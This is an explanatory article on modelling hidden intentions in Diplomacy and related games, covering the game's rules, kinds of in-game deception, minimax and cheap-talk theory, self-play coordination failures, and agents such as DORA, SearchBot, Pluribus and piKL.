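# Modelling hidden intentions in Diplomacy and other games of negotiation and deception

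## How Diplomacy is played and what its players hide

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set among the great powers of Europe before the First World War. It has no dice or cards. The players talk in private and promise each other help, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. To do well, a player has to judge what the other six are planning from what they have said and done. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the game largely because skill at calculating moves is not enough to predict whether the player controlling France will keep a promise. The general problem is modelling hidden intentions, which means estimating what another player privately plans to do and acting accordingly.

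Allan Calhamer, an American who had studied nineteenth-century European history at Harvard, finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. In 1959, after the large games companies had turned it down, he paid for 500 sets himself. Part of the idea came from the card game Hearts. Calhamer and his friends found that Hearts was best when everyone ganged up on the leader, and players who could negotiate could persuade each other to do so. In *The Invention of Diplomacy*, Calhamer recalled that the freedom to lie came up "almost incidentally". It was realistic, and it was also by far the most workable arrangement, since a rule that held players to their alliances would have required something like contract law.

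### The rules

The seven powers are Austria-Hungary (Austria for short), England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, and players go by the names of their countries. They assign the countries at random, which is the only element of chance in the game according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023). The map consists of land and sea provinces, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. Each centre maintains one unit, an army or a fleet. A power gains a centre by having a unit there at the end of an autumn turn, and keeps it until another power does the same. Whoever controls 18 centres wins. The survivors can also agree to share a draw, or stop at a time limit fixed in advance.

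Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Both begin with talks, which last half an hour before the opening moves and a quarter of an hour before later ones. Players can take someone into another room, eavesdrop, spread rumours or sign a treaty. They may say anything, and nothing they say or sign binds them. Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units. The players reveal their orders together, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake.

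All units are equally strong, and a province can hold only one. When two units try to enter the same empty province with equal strength, both stay where they were, which players call a standoff or a bounce. An unsupported attacker cannot dislodge an unsupported defender either. To advance against opposition, a unit needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. The supporting unit must be able to reach the contested province itself, but it can belong to another player. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) notes that this last rule is the basis for much of the negotiation. A power with three units seldom has enough strength of its own, but its neighbours can lend support.

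Players write orders in shorthand. "A Vie–Boh" sends the army in Vienna to Bohemia, and "A Tyr S A Vie–Boh" tells the army in Tyrolia to support that move. The support counts only if it matches what the other unit does, so if the Vienna army goes to Galicia instead, the army in Tyrolia wastes its turn.

### One request and the plans behind it

Bakhtin and colleagues use those two orders in an illustration. Austria writes to Italy suggesting that they work together, and says both should grow quickly "If you support me into BOH". Adding a board position shows what Italy has to work out. Suppose it is autumn, and Austria has an army in Vienna and a fleet in Trieste. Italy has an army in Tyrolia, which borders both Vienna and Bohemia, and has left its home centre of Venice empty. Bohemia is also empty, but a German army in Munich could move there. If it tries, the Austrian and German armies will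 bounce unless Italy's support gives Austria a strength of two against one. The request therefore makes good sense, and Italy agrees.

That exchange fits at least four pairs of plans. The results below assume that Germany stays in Munich and no other unit interferes.

| Private plans | Austria's orders | Italy's order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mean it | A Vie–Boh; F Tri holds | A Tyr S A Vie–Boh | Austria enters Bohemia |
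| Italy betrays | A Vie–Boh; F Tri holds | A Tyr–Vie | Austria enters Bohemia and loses Vienna to Italy |
| Austria betrays | A Vie–Boh; F Tri–Ven | A Tyr S A Vie–Boh | Austria enters Bohemia and takes Venice |
| Both betray | A Vie–Boh; F Tri–Ven | A Tyr–Vie | Austria takes Venice, Italy takes Vienna |

An Austria that wants Venice has good reason to send Italy the same friendly message as an Austria that wants an ally. If the Italian army in Tyrolia gives support, it has to stay where it is and cannot return to defend Venice. Austria can then keep its word about Bohemia and still attack Venice with its fleet in Trieste, which the message never mentioned.

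Italy's betrayal is riskier than it looks in the table. If Germany does march on Bohemia, the Austrian army bounces, stays in Vienna and blocks the Italian army. Italy then gains nothing and has revealed its intentions to everyone. So before deciding whether to betray Austria, Italy wants to know what Germany is planning, and Germany may have been talking to Austria.

Players call a betrayal of this kind a stab. In *The Game of Diplomacy* (1978), a strategy guide, the experienced postal player Sharp argues that the game is decided during negotiation, away from the board, and that a stab is only possible because of the big lie that sets it up. He seems right about negotiation, but his claim that a stab requires a big lie is too strong, as the Austrian fleet suggests and one of his own examples, discussed below, confirms.

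### Facts, roles and intentions

Games differ in what players don't know. Poker mostly involves hidden facts, since each player bets on cards that the others cannot see. The party game Werewolf involves hidden roles. A moderator secretly makes a few players werewolves and the rest villagers. The werewolves know each other and kill a villager every night. By day, the whole group argues about who the werewolves are and votes to eliminate a suspect. Working out roles from what players say and how they vote is a problem in its own right.

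In Diplomacy, every unit and supply centre is in plain view, there are no secret teams, and everyone knows that each player wants 18 centres. The players hide their intentions and their conversations with each other. Whether England spoke to Russia before the autumn moves is a settled fact, like the identity of a hidden card or a player's role in Werewolf. Intentions are harder to model because Italy may say yes to Austria before making up its mind, and it can change its mind until the orders go in, so there may be nothing definite yet to discover. Italy's choice also depends partly on what it expects of Austria and Germany, who are forming their own expectations about Italy.

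Knowing a player's aim is also less useful in Diplomacy than in Werewolf. Once the villagers in Werewolf know who the werewolves are, they know which side each player is on. A Diplomacy player who wants to win may help Austria one year and attack it the next. *Introduction to Diplomacy* explains that only one player can win, and must defeat all the others to do so, yet every player does better by cooperating with some of them from time to time.

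### Lies, deception and broken commitments

People who write about Diplomacy often use "lying" loosely, for any sort of treachery. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separate three distinct but overlapping notions.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. Renegade Game Studios includes a small lie in its explanation of blocked moves. Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will move out. Germany orders its army from Berlin into Prussia and its fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Russia orders its army to hold, as it had planned, so neither German unit can move. Russia has also broken a commitment, but a lie need not involve one. If England falsely tells Italy that France is about to attack, England has lied without promising anything.

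Deception includes more than lying, because true statements can also mislead. A good example is Sharp's account of an opening called the Key Lepanto. In spring, Austria lets an Italian army into Trieste, an Austrian home centre, on the understanding that it will move on to Serbia in autumn. Italy orders the move as agreed, but has arranged for Turkey to send an army from Bulgaria into Serbia on the same turn. The two armies bounce, so the Italian army is still in Trieste at the end of the year and Italy gains the centre. Italy has stabbed Austria "while doing exactly what Austria asked him", so comparing its orders with its promises would show no discrepancy.

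A player can also break a commitment without lying. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany sincerely agrees with England to move to Sweden, then grows worried about France and moves to Denmark instead, without telling England. They count this as deception because England still holds a false belief and may act on it, for instance by ordering support for a move that never comes. That definition suits the measure they were building, which compares messages with orders, but it is broader than the ordinary meaning of deception. In the ordinary sense, whether Germany deceived anyone depends on why it kept quiet, and it might just have run out of time. The term "broken commitment" fits the case better because it doesn't assume a motive.

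Motives are hard to work out even afterwards. Sharp, playing France, once agreed with Italy that both would move to Piedmont and bounce. They later dropped the plan, but Sharp forgot to change the order, and a French army entered Piedmont. The move was a mistake, but Sharp took advantage of it and continued into Tyrolia and then Bohemia, so to Italy it must have looked much like an invasion.

Since a mistaken order stands, players can also fake mistakes. Sharp describes Austria caught between Russia, with an army in Rumania, and Turkey, with one in Bulgaria. Each wants Austrian support into the other's province. Austria orders support for a *Turkish* army moving from Rumania to Bulgaria, which helps nobody because the army in Rumania is Russian. Austria then tells Russia that it wrote "Turkish" where it meant "Russian", and tells Turkey that it swapped the two provinces. Sharp concedes that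 probably neither believes the excuse, but neither can prove anything and both still need Austria.

### Press and no-press

Players call the messages they exchange "press", and a game with messages is a press game. *Press* (1994), a help file for games played by e-mail, lists three varieties: white press shows who sent it, grey press is anonymous, and black press is forged to seem to come from someone else. With black press, the reader has to wonder who sent the message as well as whether they mean it.

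In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, nobody may send messages. The rules for moving are the same, and players still need each other's support. They have to coordinate through their orders, which are their only means of communication, as The Diplomatic Pouch, a magazine for the hobby, points out. Players develop what *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls signalling moves, which show intent to other players and may have little tactical purpose. Supporting a neighbour into a province it wants is a fairly clear offer of friendship. Players usually take an early move into one of their home centres as an act of war.

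In *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press?*, a discussion on a site for playing Diplomacy online, Octavious (2018) argued that gunboat, in which players cannot exchange messages, has no real alliances because nobody can make a promise, and so nobody can break one: "It is possible to mislead, but impossible to lie." This seems about right for most moves, which assert nothing. It is less clear once regular players share a convention about what a particular odd-looking order means, because a player could then use the signal insincerely. Either way, gunboat players still have hidden intentions, but they have less evidence about each other's intentions and fewer ways to plant false evidence.

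### Terms for reasoning about other players

In the Bohemia example, suppose Austria thinks that Italy will support the move with probability 0.7 and march into Vienna with probability 0.3. This is Austria's estimate of Italy's *policy*, the probability distribution over the actions a player may take in a given situation. Suppose also that reaching Bohemia with Vienna safe is worth 1 to Austria, reaching it but losing Vienna is worth −2, and staying at home is worth 0. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Moving therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, slightly better than staying. Moving is the better choice only if Austria thinks the probability of Italy's support is above two thirds. If Austria's estimate were 0.6, the same move on the same board would have an expected value of −0.2.

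Italy's "yes" should raise Austria's estimate of Italy's honesty only to the extent that an honest Italy is more likely to say yes than a treacherous one. If both would always say yes, Austria learns nothing from the answer.

Italy can profit from an empty Vienna only if Austria trusts Italy enough to leave the city. So Italy has to think about what Austria believes about Italy. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*: attributing beliefs, wants and intentions to others, and keeping them apart from one's own. It can be nested, as when Austria suspects that Italy is counting on Austria's trust.

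In a *two-player zero-sum game*, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. Diplomacy is similar in that once players have taken all the neutral centres, they can gain more only by taking them from each other. But Diplomacy has seven players, so Austria and Italy can both gain at Turkey's expense, which gives them something to negotiate about.

An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Some games have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. Even a driver who has perfectly mastered one of these is dangerous in a country that uses the other.

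A program can learn a policy in two main ways. In *self-play*, it plays against copies of itself many times and shifts towards whatever wins. In *behavioural cloning*, it is trained on records of games between people to predict the move a person made in each position. Self-play needs no human examples, but it prepares a program only for opponents that play as it does. Cloning produces a policy that resembles human play, including its blunders.

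## Why chess and Go can be won without knowing the opponent's plans

A chess player may try to hide an attack while preparing it over several moves, but a strong program doesn't need to guess the plan. The player can carry it out only through legal moves, and the program can work those out from the board. It looks for a move that leaves it well placed even after the best reply. If the player chooses a different reply, the program will do at least as well.

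Much as in chess and Go, a player can play any finite two-player zero-sum game well without knowing the opponent's plans, even when both players move at the same time and so have something to hide. Diplomacy is different because its players need help from people whose plans they can't see.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved the result behind this in 1928. Call the first player's policy x and the second player's y, and let u(x, y) be the first player's expected winnings, which are also the second player's expected losses. In any finite game of this kind,

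max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

On the left side of the equation, the first player has to announce a policy, and the second picks the most damaging response. On the right side, the second player has to announce first. Announcing first is often a handicap for a player who must name a definite action. The theorem shows that this handicap disappears when players can announce probabilities and leave the final choice to chance. Both sides then equal v, the value of the game.

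The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each put down a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose every round to an opponent who has noticed. If the first player shows heads with probability p, the expected winnings are 2p − 1 when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p when the opponent shows tails. These are negatives of each other, so one is below zero unless p is one half, when both are zero. A player who tosses the coin therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who knows how the player is choosing.

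Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that Diplomacy often produces positions in which both players should randomise. For example, an attacker might threaten two supply centres when the defender has only one unit to cover them. In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole position, so the best policy needs no randomness, and a player could publish it in advance without losing anything. The games are far too large for anyone to work out that policy exactly, but a program can get close enough to beat every human player.

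Self-play can find an equilibrium because each copy of the program learns to exploit the other's predictable choices. In regret matching, a standard method, the program calculates after each round how much better or worse each action would have done than its current policy. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If one copy starts to favour heads in matching pennies, the other builds up regret for the winning reply and plays it more often, which makes heads unprofitable for the first. The policies keep swinging, but in two-player zero-sum games their average over all the rounds converges to an equilibrium.

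If a game has more than one equilibrium, two separate runs might arrive at different ones. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that this is harmless with two players, because a policy from any equilibrium secures the value of the game by itself. Policies from different runs therefore still form an equilibrium when they meet.

### Talk between two enemies

In a two-player zero-sum game, it also makes no difference whether the players can talk. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) models this with the Allied landings in France in 1944. The Allies can attack Calais or Normandy, and the Germans can defend only one. Attacking a defended place gains the Allies nothing. Landing at an undefended Normandy is worth 1 to them, and an undefended Calais, the easier crossing, is worth a larger amount, *a*. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

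In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + a) and expect to gain a/(1 + a). If a is 1.4, they attack Calais about 42% of the time and expect to gain 0.58. Calais is the better target, but the Allies attack it less than half the time because the Germans guard it more often.

If the Allies announce a destination beforehand, they can still secure 0.58 by picking the announcement at random and attacking with the same probabilities as before. The Germans can still hold them to 0.58 by ignoring the announcement. So in equilibrium, the announcement can't change what either side expects to get. If the Germans could learn something useful from it, they would lose less and the Allies would gain less by the same amount, so the Allies would do better to announce at random. Economists call messages like these *cheap talk*, because sending them does not itself change the payoffs or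 commit the sender to anything.

Real commanders do lie to each other, and the Allies went to great trouble to make the Germans expect an attack on Calais. Crawford explains such lies by the fact that not everyone reasons perfectly. Some receivers believe what they hear, others assume the opposite, and some senders lie or tell the truth out of habit. If a is 1.4, believers outnumber receivers who assume the opposite by three to one, and habitual liars outnumber habitual truth-tellers by the same margin, then a fully rational sender will announce Calais and land in Normandy, as long as believers make up less than about 58% of receivers and rational senders less than about 26% of senders. The lie benefits the sender because some receivers make a mistake. In Diplomacy, talk can help even players who make no mistakes, since two allies may both gain when one learns what the other will do.

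### Seven players and many equilibria

The theorem requires two players. Austria could apply it to Diplomacy by treating the other six powers as a single opponent, but the guarantee would be nearly worthless, because six powers acting together could crush the seventh. A player following a policy designed for that case would also reject every offer of help, and a power seldom gets far without help.

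An equilibrium among seven players offers less protection than one between two. It ensures only that no player gains by deviating alone while the other six follow it. A player who follows it can still do very badly if two others deviate together, or if the others are playing a different equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the second danger with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from everyone else. For three players on a clock face, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so is 1, 5 and 9. But if one player takes 12 from the first arrangement and another takes 1 from the second, they end up next to each other, even though each has correctly worked out an equilibrium.

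The same thing can happen between allies in no-press Diplomacy. Suppose England has a fleet in the North Sea, France has an army in Burgundy, and an unsupported German army holds Belgium, which borders both. England and France want to dislodge the German army, but neither can do it alone, so one has to attack while the other supports. For simplicity, suppose success is worth 1 to each of them, whoever moves in.

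| | French army attacks | French army supports the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| **English fleet attacks** | Both attacks fail (0 each) | Fleet takes Belgium (1 each) |
| **English fleet supports the army** | Army takes Belgium (1 each) | Nobody attacks (0 each) |

Two of these outcomes are equilibria with a perfect score, and self-play will settle on whichever happened to do slightly better early in training. Suppose the fleet always leads in one training run and the army always leads in a second. Agents from either run take Belgium every time they play with their own copies. But if England comes from the first run and France from the second, both attack, and the German army stays where it is. If England comes from the second run and France from the first, both order support for an attack that nobody makes. If runs settle on each outcome equally often, agents from separate runs will fail half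 the time. More training wouldn't help, because each agent already plays perfectly with itself.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) describes robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right when they meet. Robots trained in separate runs crash half the time. The rule each robot learned is a *convention*, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, defines as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem among alternatives. The rules of the game don't determine which convention other people use, so an agent can't learn it by playing against itself.

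A feature of the game can sometimes suggest a sensible choice. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested two agents that each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the other is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play agents settled on one of the nine, scored 1 with their training partners and failed with agents from other runs. The researchers then trained agents not to rely on arbitrary labels, since a stranger might label the nine equivalent levers differently. These agents chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, and scored 0.9 with strangers too.

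That remedy has worked less well in richer games. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes self-play agents in a cooking game that put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal to their partner. The signal meant nothing to an unfamiliar partner, and some agents stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong dish. Hu and colleagues' method helped in most kitchen layouts, but the scores were still far below those of agents playing with their own copies.

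Players who can talk would normally solve the Belgian problem with one sentence. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe two colleagues who want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. One says where she is going, and since she has no reason to mislead him, the other goes there too. This works because they share a language, which is itself a convention. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a job applicant could say "swordfish" to mean that her ability is high and "sauerkraut" to mean that it is low, and this would be an equilibrium as long as the employer understood the code. An agent that learns to talk only with copies of itself has no particular reason to end up with English. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that earlier self-play experiments had produced agents that did well at their tasks in a language nobody else could interpret.

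Some agents can now cooperate much better with partners they haven't trained with. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer code and improve them using only feedback from self-play. The resulting agents achieved the best results so far on the newer cooking game and on Yokai, another cooperative game. In the card game Hanabi, where people often agree on conventions before playing, the researchers gave the agents those conventions in plain English, and the agents beat earlier methods when paired with an unfamiliar bot. However, the language models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, which presumably gives them some information about what a stranger will find natural.

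### What it is worth to know an ally's intention

Even when two allies agree on who should attack and who should support, one of them may not mean it. Suppose that Italy has promised to support an Austrian attack this turn. If Italy keeps its promise, Austria will gain 2 centres. If Italy breaks it, Austria's army will be out of position and Austria will lose 3. Holding still gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that Italy keeps its promise, the expected value of attacking is

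2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.6.

At p = 0.5, Austria would lose half a centre on average by attacking, so it should hold. If Austria knew Italy's decision before writing its own orders, it would attack the half of the time when attacking would gain 2 centres, and hold the other half, losing nothing. Knowing Italy's intention would therefore raise Austria's average gain from 0 to 1 centre, in a game where players start with three or four.

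The benefit of learning Italy's decision in advance depends on how uncertain Austria was. It is greatest at p = 0.6, where attacking and holding are equally good for Austria and the information is worth 1.2 centres. At p = 0.9, Austria would attack anyway, and the information is worth only 0.3 centres.

A player in matching pennies would also benefit from knowing which side the opponent will show. The opponent can make that impossible to know by tossing the coin, but a player who tosses too will break even on average without the information. Austria can also play safe, by holding every turn, but it will never reach 18 centres that way. Unlike the opponent in matching pennies, an honest Italy wants Austria to know its intention, because Italy's support will achieve nothing if Austria doesn't attack.

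### Learning Diplomacy from scratch

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research tested how far self-play could get in no-press Diplomacy without learning from any human games. Diplomacy is hard for a program because it has more than two players and a huge number of possible moves. A player may have up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each, so the number of possible combinations in a turn often exceeds 10²⁰. To separate the two problems, the researchers also used a popular variant in which only France and Austria play, which keeps the same map and rules but makes the game two-player zero-sum.

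Their agent, DORA, used two neural networks. One estimated how good a position was for each player, and the other proposed sets of orders. On each turn of a training game, DORA worked through these steps:

1. The second network proposed 250 sets of orders for each player, and the program kept the 50 it rated most likely.
2. The program simulated the results one turn ahead, used the first network to evaluate the new positions, and calculated an approximate equilibrium by regret matching.
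3. It looked for better orders by taking a promising set, choosing a spot on the map and changing the orders of the units around it. If a changed set did better against the equilibrium, the program added it to the list and calculated the equilibrium again.
4. It trained the first network to predict the value of that equilibrium and the second to propose the orders that the equilibrium used.

The third step matters because good orders can be very rare. In one game, Austria had more than four million legal combinations of orders, and only two of them would drive a French army out of Tyrolia. An early version of the agent overlooked both, but human players spotted them quickly.

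DORA beat top human players in the two-player variant. The five who accepted an invitation to play it ranked 1st, 8th, 16th, 22nd and 29th on webDiplomacy, a site for online games. They could practise against DORA as often as they liked before the official games, so they had every chance to learn its habits. DORA played 26 games against them, and none of the five finished with a winning record. It won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which players consider much harder to play. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

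The results were different in the seven-player game. The researchers put one copy of an agent in a game with six copies of another, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of its number of centres. If the two agents were equally good, the single copy would average a seventh of the score, or 14.3%. The opponents included SearchBot, which learned from human games and also searched for an equilibrium on each turn. The researchers also trained an agent that started with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play, during which a fixed human-like policy proposed its moves.

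| One copy of | Six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent that began with human games | 2.2% |

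DORA did slightly worse than average among six SearchBots, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored almost nothing. Both results would make sense if DORA had learned to play well within an equilibrium that the human-like agents didn't share. Games between two DORA runs are even better evidence of this. Whichever run was outnumbered scored far below the one-seventh average, which is hard to attribute to a difference in skill because the same method produced both. As in the Belgian example, agents from different runs may not agree on who attacks and who supports.

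DORA probably struggled partly because it was a weak player in general. An earlier agent, trained from scratch without the search for better orders, scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, and 8.0% after a short period of further training with the search. But extra self-play could also make an agent worse. The agent whose training began with human games scored 36.3% against SearchBots after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000, which suggests that its play was gradually becoming less like that of people.

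In 2021, DORA played seven-player games only against other programs, and not all its results were bad. Against six copies of DipNet, which imitates human moves without searching, DORA scored 22.8%, well above the one-seventh expected if all players were equal, although SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues reported that a self-play agent of this kind had also done poorly in games with several human players. By then researchers were using methods such as piKL to keep self-play close to human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) introduced Diplodocus, an agent that takes this approach.

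### Flawed opponents and six-player poker

Chess and poker players don't need to know what their opponents are thinking, although good players do study their opponents. A poker player who notices that someone bluffs too often will call more of their bets and win more money. Brown and Sandholm agree that adapting to an opponent can help. Against someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only breaks even, while a player who switches to paper wins every round. But the opponent may then start playing scissors. In more complicated games, a player who sticks to the equilibrium will usually profit anyway, because opponents make mistakes.

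Results against DORA show how much an accurate model of an opponent can help. Of several programs trained purely to beat a fixed copy of DORA in the two-player game, the best won 90.5% of the time. An exact equilibrium policy would have prevented this, so DORA was still some way from equilibrium, even though it beat the top human players. In a two-player zero-sum game, then, modelling the opponent helps a player win by more or beat a program that falls short of equilibrium, but a player who reached equilibrium would not need it to avoid losing on average.

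Six-player poker is a more awkward case, because self-play mastered it without a minimax guarantee. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus learned no-limit Texas hold'em from scratch in eight days on a single server, using rented computing time that they estimated would cost about $144. It used search to refine its decisions during play, but never adapted to its opponents' habits. They tested it against professionals who had each won more than a million dollars. In one experiment, a single copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals at a time and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the scale of the stakes, and this is a very high win rate against such strong players. In the other experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by 32 thousandths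 of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Pluribus therefore beat people both when it was outnumbered and when it was in the majority, whereas a single DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggested in 2022 that self-play may have been enough in poker because the game gives players few opportunities to cooperate. This is plausible, though comparing two such different games can't prove it. Poker players have traditionally considered it a mistake to end one round by calling a bet and then open the next with a bet, but Pluribus did this far more often than professionals do. This fits the explanation because an unusual bet can succeed without another player's cooperation. In Diplomacy, if France orders support for an attack that England would never think of making, the support is wasted.

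## Predicting other players from the board alone

In no-press Diplomacy, players can judge each other's intentions only from the position of the units and the orders from earlier turns. These can still reveal a lot, because everyone can see who attacked whom, who helped whom and who left a border open. Players can signal by supporting a neighbour, and *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) notes that they can also declare war by massing units on a border, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Even an impossible order can carry a message. If Russia orders its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, France may take this as a suggestion to attack England.

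Signals are a poor substitute for talking. Paquette and colleagues counted how often people supported another power's unit, and how often the attack or defence would have failed without that support. In games with private messages, 14.4% of support orders went to another power, and 23.6% of those made the difference. In no-press games, 14.7% went to another power, but only 7.7% of those made the difference. People who can't talk try to help each other about as often, but their support makes the difference only about a third as often. Some of the orders that achieved nothing were probably signals and others were wrong guesses about what an ally would do, but the counts don't distinguish them.

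### Imitation, best responses and equilibrium search

Until 2019, the strongest Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. Paquette and colleagues instead trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate the moves in more than 150,000 human games. DipNet estimates the probability of each legal order from the current position and the previous turn's orders. Its encoding of those earlier orders helps show which powers are friendly with each other. For example, if an army in Marseille supported another army's move from Paris to Burgundy, the input includes the owners of both armies and the power that the move threatened.

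DipNet predicted a human player's next order correctly 61.3% of the time when given the orders the player had already issued to other units that turn. It predicted a player's complete set of orders 23.5% of the time. Without the previous turn's orders as input, its accuracy on single orders fell only to 60.3%, so most of what the network could predict came from the position itself.

DipNet assumes only that other players will do what people did in similar positions. It chooses its own orders the same way, without checking whether they are good.

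*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to choose moves that work well against the orders other players are predicted to give. The program started from a network that imitated people. On each turn of a training game, it sampled orders that the other six players might give and orders it could give itself. It tried each of its own options against the same sampled oppon
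orders, used a second network to evaluate the resulting positions, and played the option with the best average evaluation. The researchers then trained new networks on these games and repeated the process.

This method assumes that the other players will behave like earlier versions of the agent. One variant used only the latest version, while another picked an earlier version at random so that the agent would not adapt too closely to a single style of play. All the agents beat DipNet, but the type that did best against the other newly trained agents gained least against imitators of human play. One copy of it scored 19.4% against six DipNets, compared with 26.4% for another type and 14.3% for an equal share. This may be a mild case of the problem with pure self-play in Diplomacy, since each round of training makes the imagined opponents less like real people.

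SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, kept its predictions closer to human play. On each turn, it took the sets of orders to which an imitation network gave the highest probability for each player, used regret matching to look for an equilibrium among them, and played its own part in that equilibrium. This method assumes that everyone will choose well this turn from a list of human-looking options, and that everyone, including SearchBot, will play like the imitation network from the next turn onwards.

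SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy and scored 26.6%, which placed it 17th among 901 no-press players. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in it. These experts averaged 39.1% when playing alone against six copies of DipNet, but 5.7% against six copies of SearchBot.

Another of their agents, BRBot, shows the danger of relying too heavily on imitation. It picks the best reply on the assumption that the other players will follow the imitation network exactly. Against six copies of that network it scored 69.3%, well above SearchBot's 52.7%. Against six SearchBots, which did not make the imitation network's mistakes, it scored only 11.1%.

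### How piKL predicts a player

SearchBot played well, but Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that equilibrium search predicted human orders much less accurately than imitation, which predicted well but played weakly. An agent trained purely by self-play was even less accurate than equilibrium search, at 29.1%.

People do plan, however, so a model of planning ought to help predict their moves. Jacob and colleagues found evidence of this in chess. An imitation network predicted 53.2% of moves by players rated 1900 to 1999, and adding a search that stayed close to the network's predictions raised this to 54.3%. The gain was larger for stronger players, who presumably look further ahead.

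For Diplomacy, they developed an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high expected value but also tends to act as people usually do. An imitation network supplies the usual behaviour, which is called the anchor policy and written τ. The player's own policy is π, and piKL assumes that the player maximises

expected value of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

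D(π ‖ τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)).

The divergence between π and τ is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows quickly when π puts a lot of probability on actions that are rare under τ, so a player incurs a large penalty for doing what people hardly ever do. The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of this penalty. If λ is very large, the predicted player follows the anchor policy, τ. If it is close to zero, the player takes whichever action is worth most.

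The policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form. Each action gets the weight

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where Q(a) is the action's expected value, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. An action is therefore likely if people often choose it, if it pays well, or both.

Suppose the program wants to predict whether Italy will attack its ally Austria. In similar positions, people kept the alliance 80% of the time and attacked 20% of the time. Keeping the alliance is worth 0.3 to Italy and attacking is worth 0.5. With λ = 1, the weights are

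- keep the alliance: 0.8 × exp(0.3) = 1.08
- attack: 0.2 × exp(0.5) = 0.33

so the predicted chance of loyalty is 1.08 / 1.41, or about 77%. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × exp(3) = 16.1 and 0.2 × exp(5) = 29.7, and the chance of loyalty falls to about 35%. The table shows why these are the best compromises.

| Italy's policy | Expected value | KL divergence | Value minus penalty, λ = 1 | Value minus penalty, λ = 0.1 |
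|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% loyal (the anchor) | 0.340 | 0 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 77% loyal | 0.347 | 0.003 | **0.343** | 0.346 |
| 35% loyal | 0.430 | 0.474 | −0.045 | **0.382** |
| Always attacks | 0.500 | 1.609 | −1.109 | 0.339 |

Even at λ = 0.1, Italy does not always attack, because it would gain less from the last few attacks than it would lose by straying so far from normal behaviour.

This is only one step of the calculation, because the value of attacking depends on what Austria does, and Austria is making predictions about Italy. The program therefore goes through many iterations:

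1. It calculates the value of each player's actions, assuming that the others follow the policies it currently predicts for them.
2. It combines those values with the anchor, as above, to get a new policy for each player.
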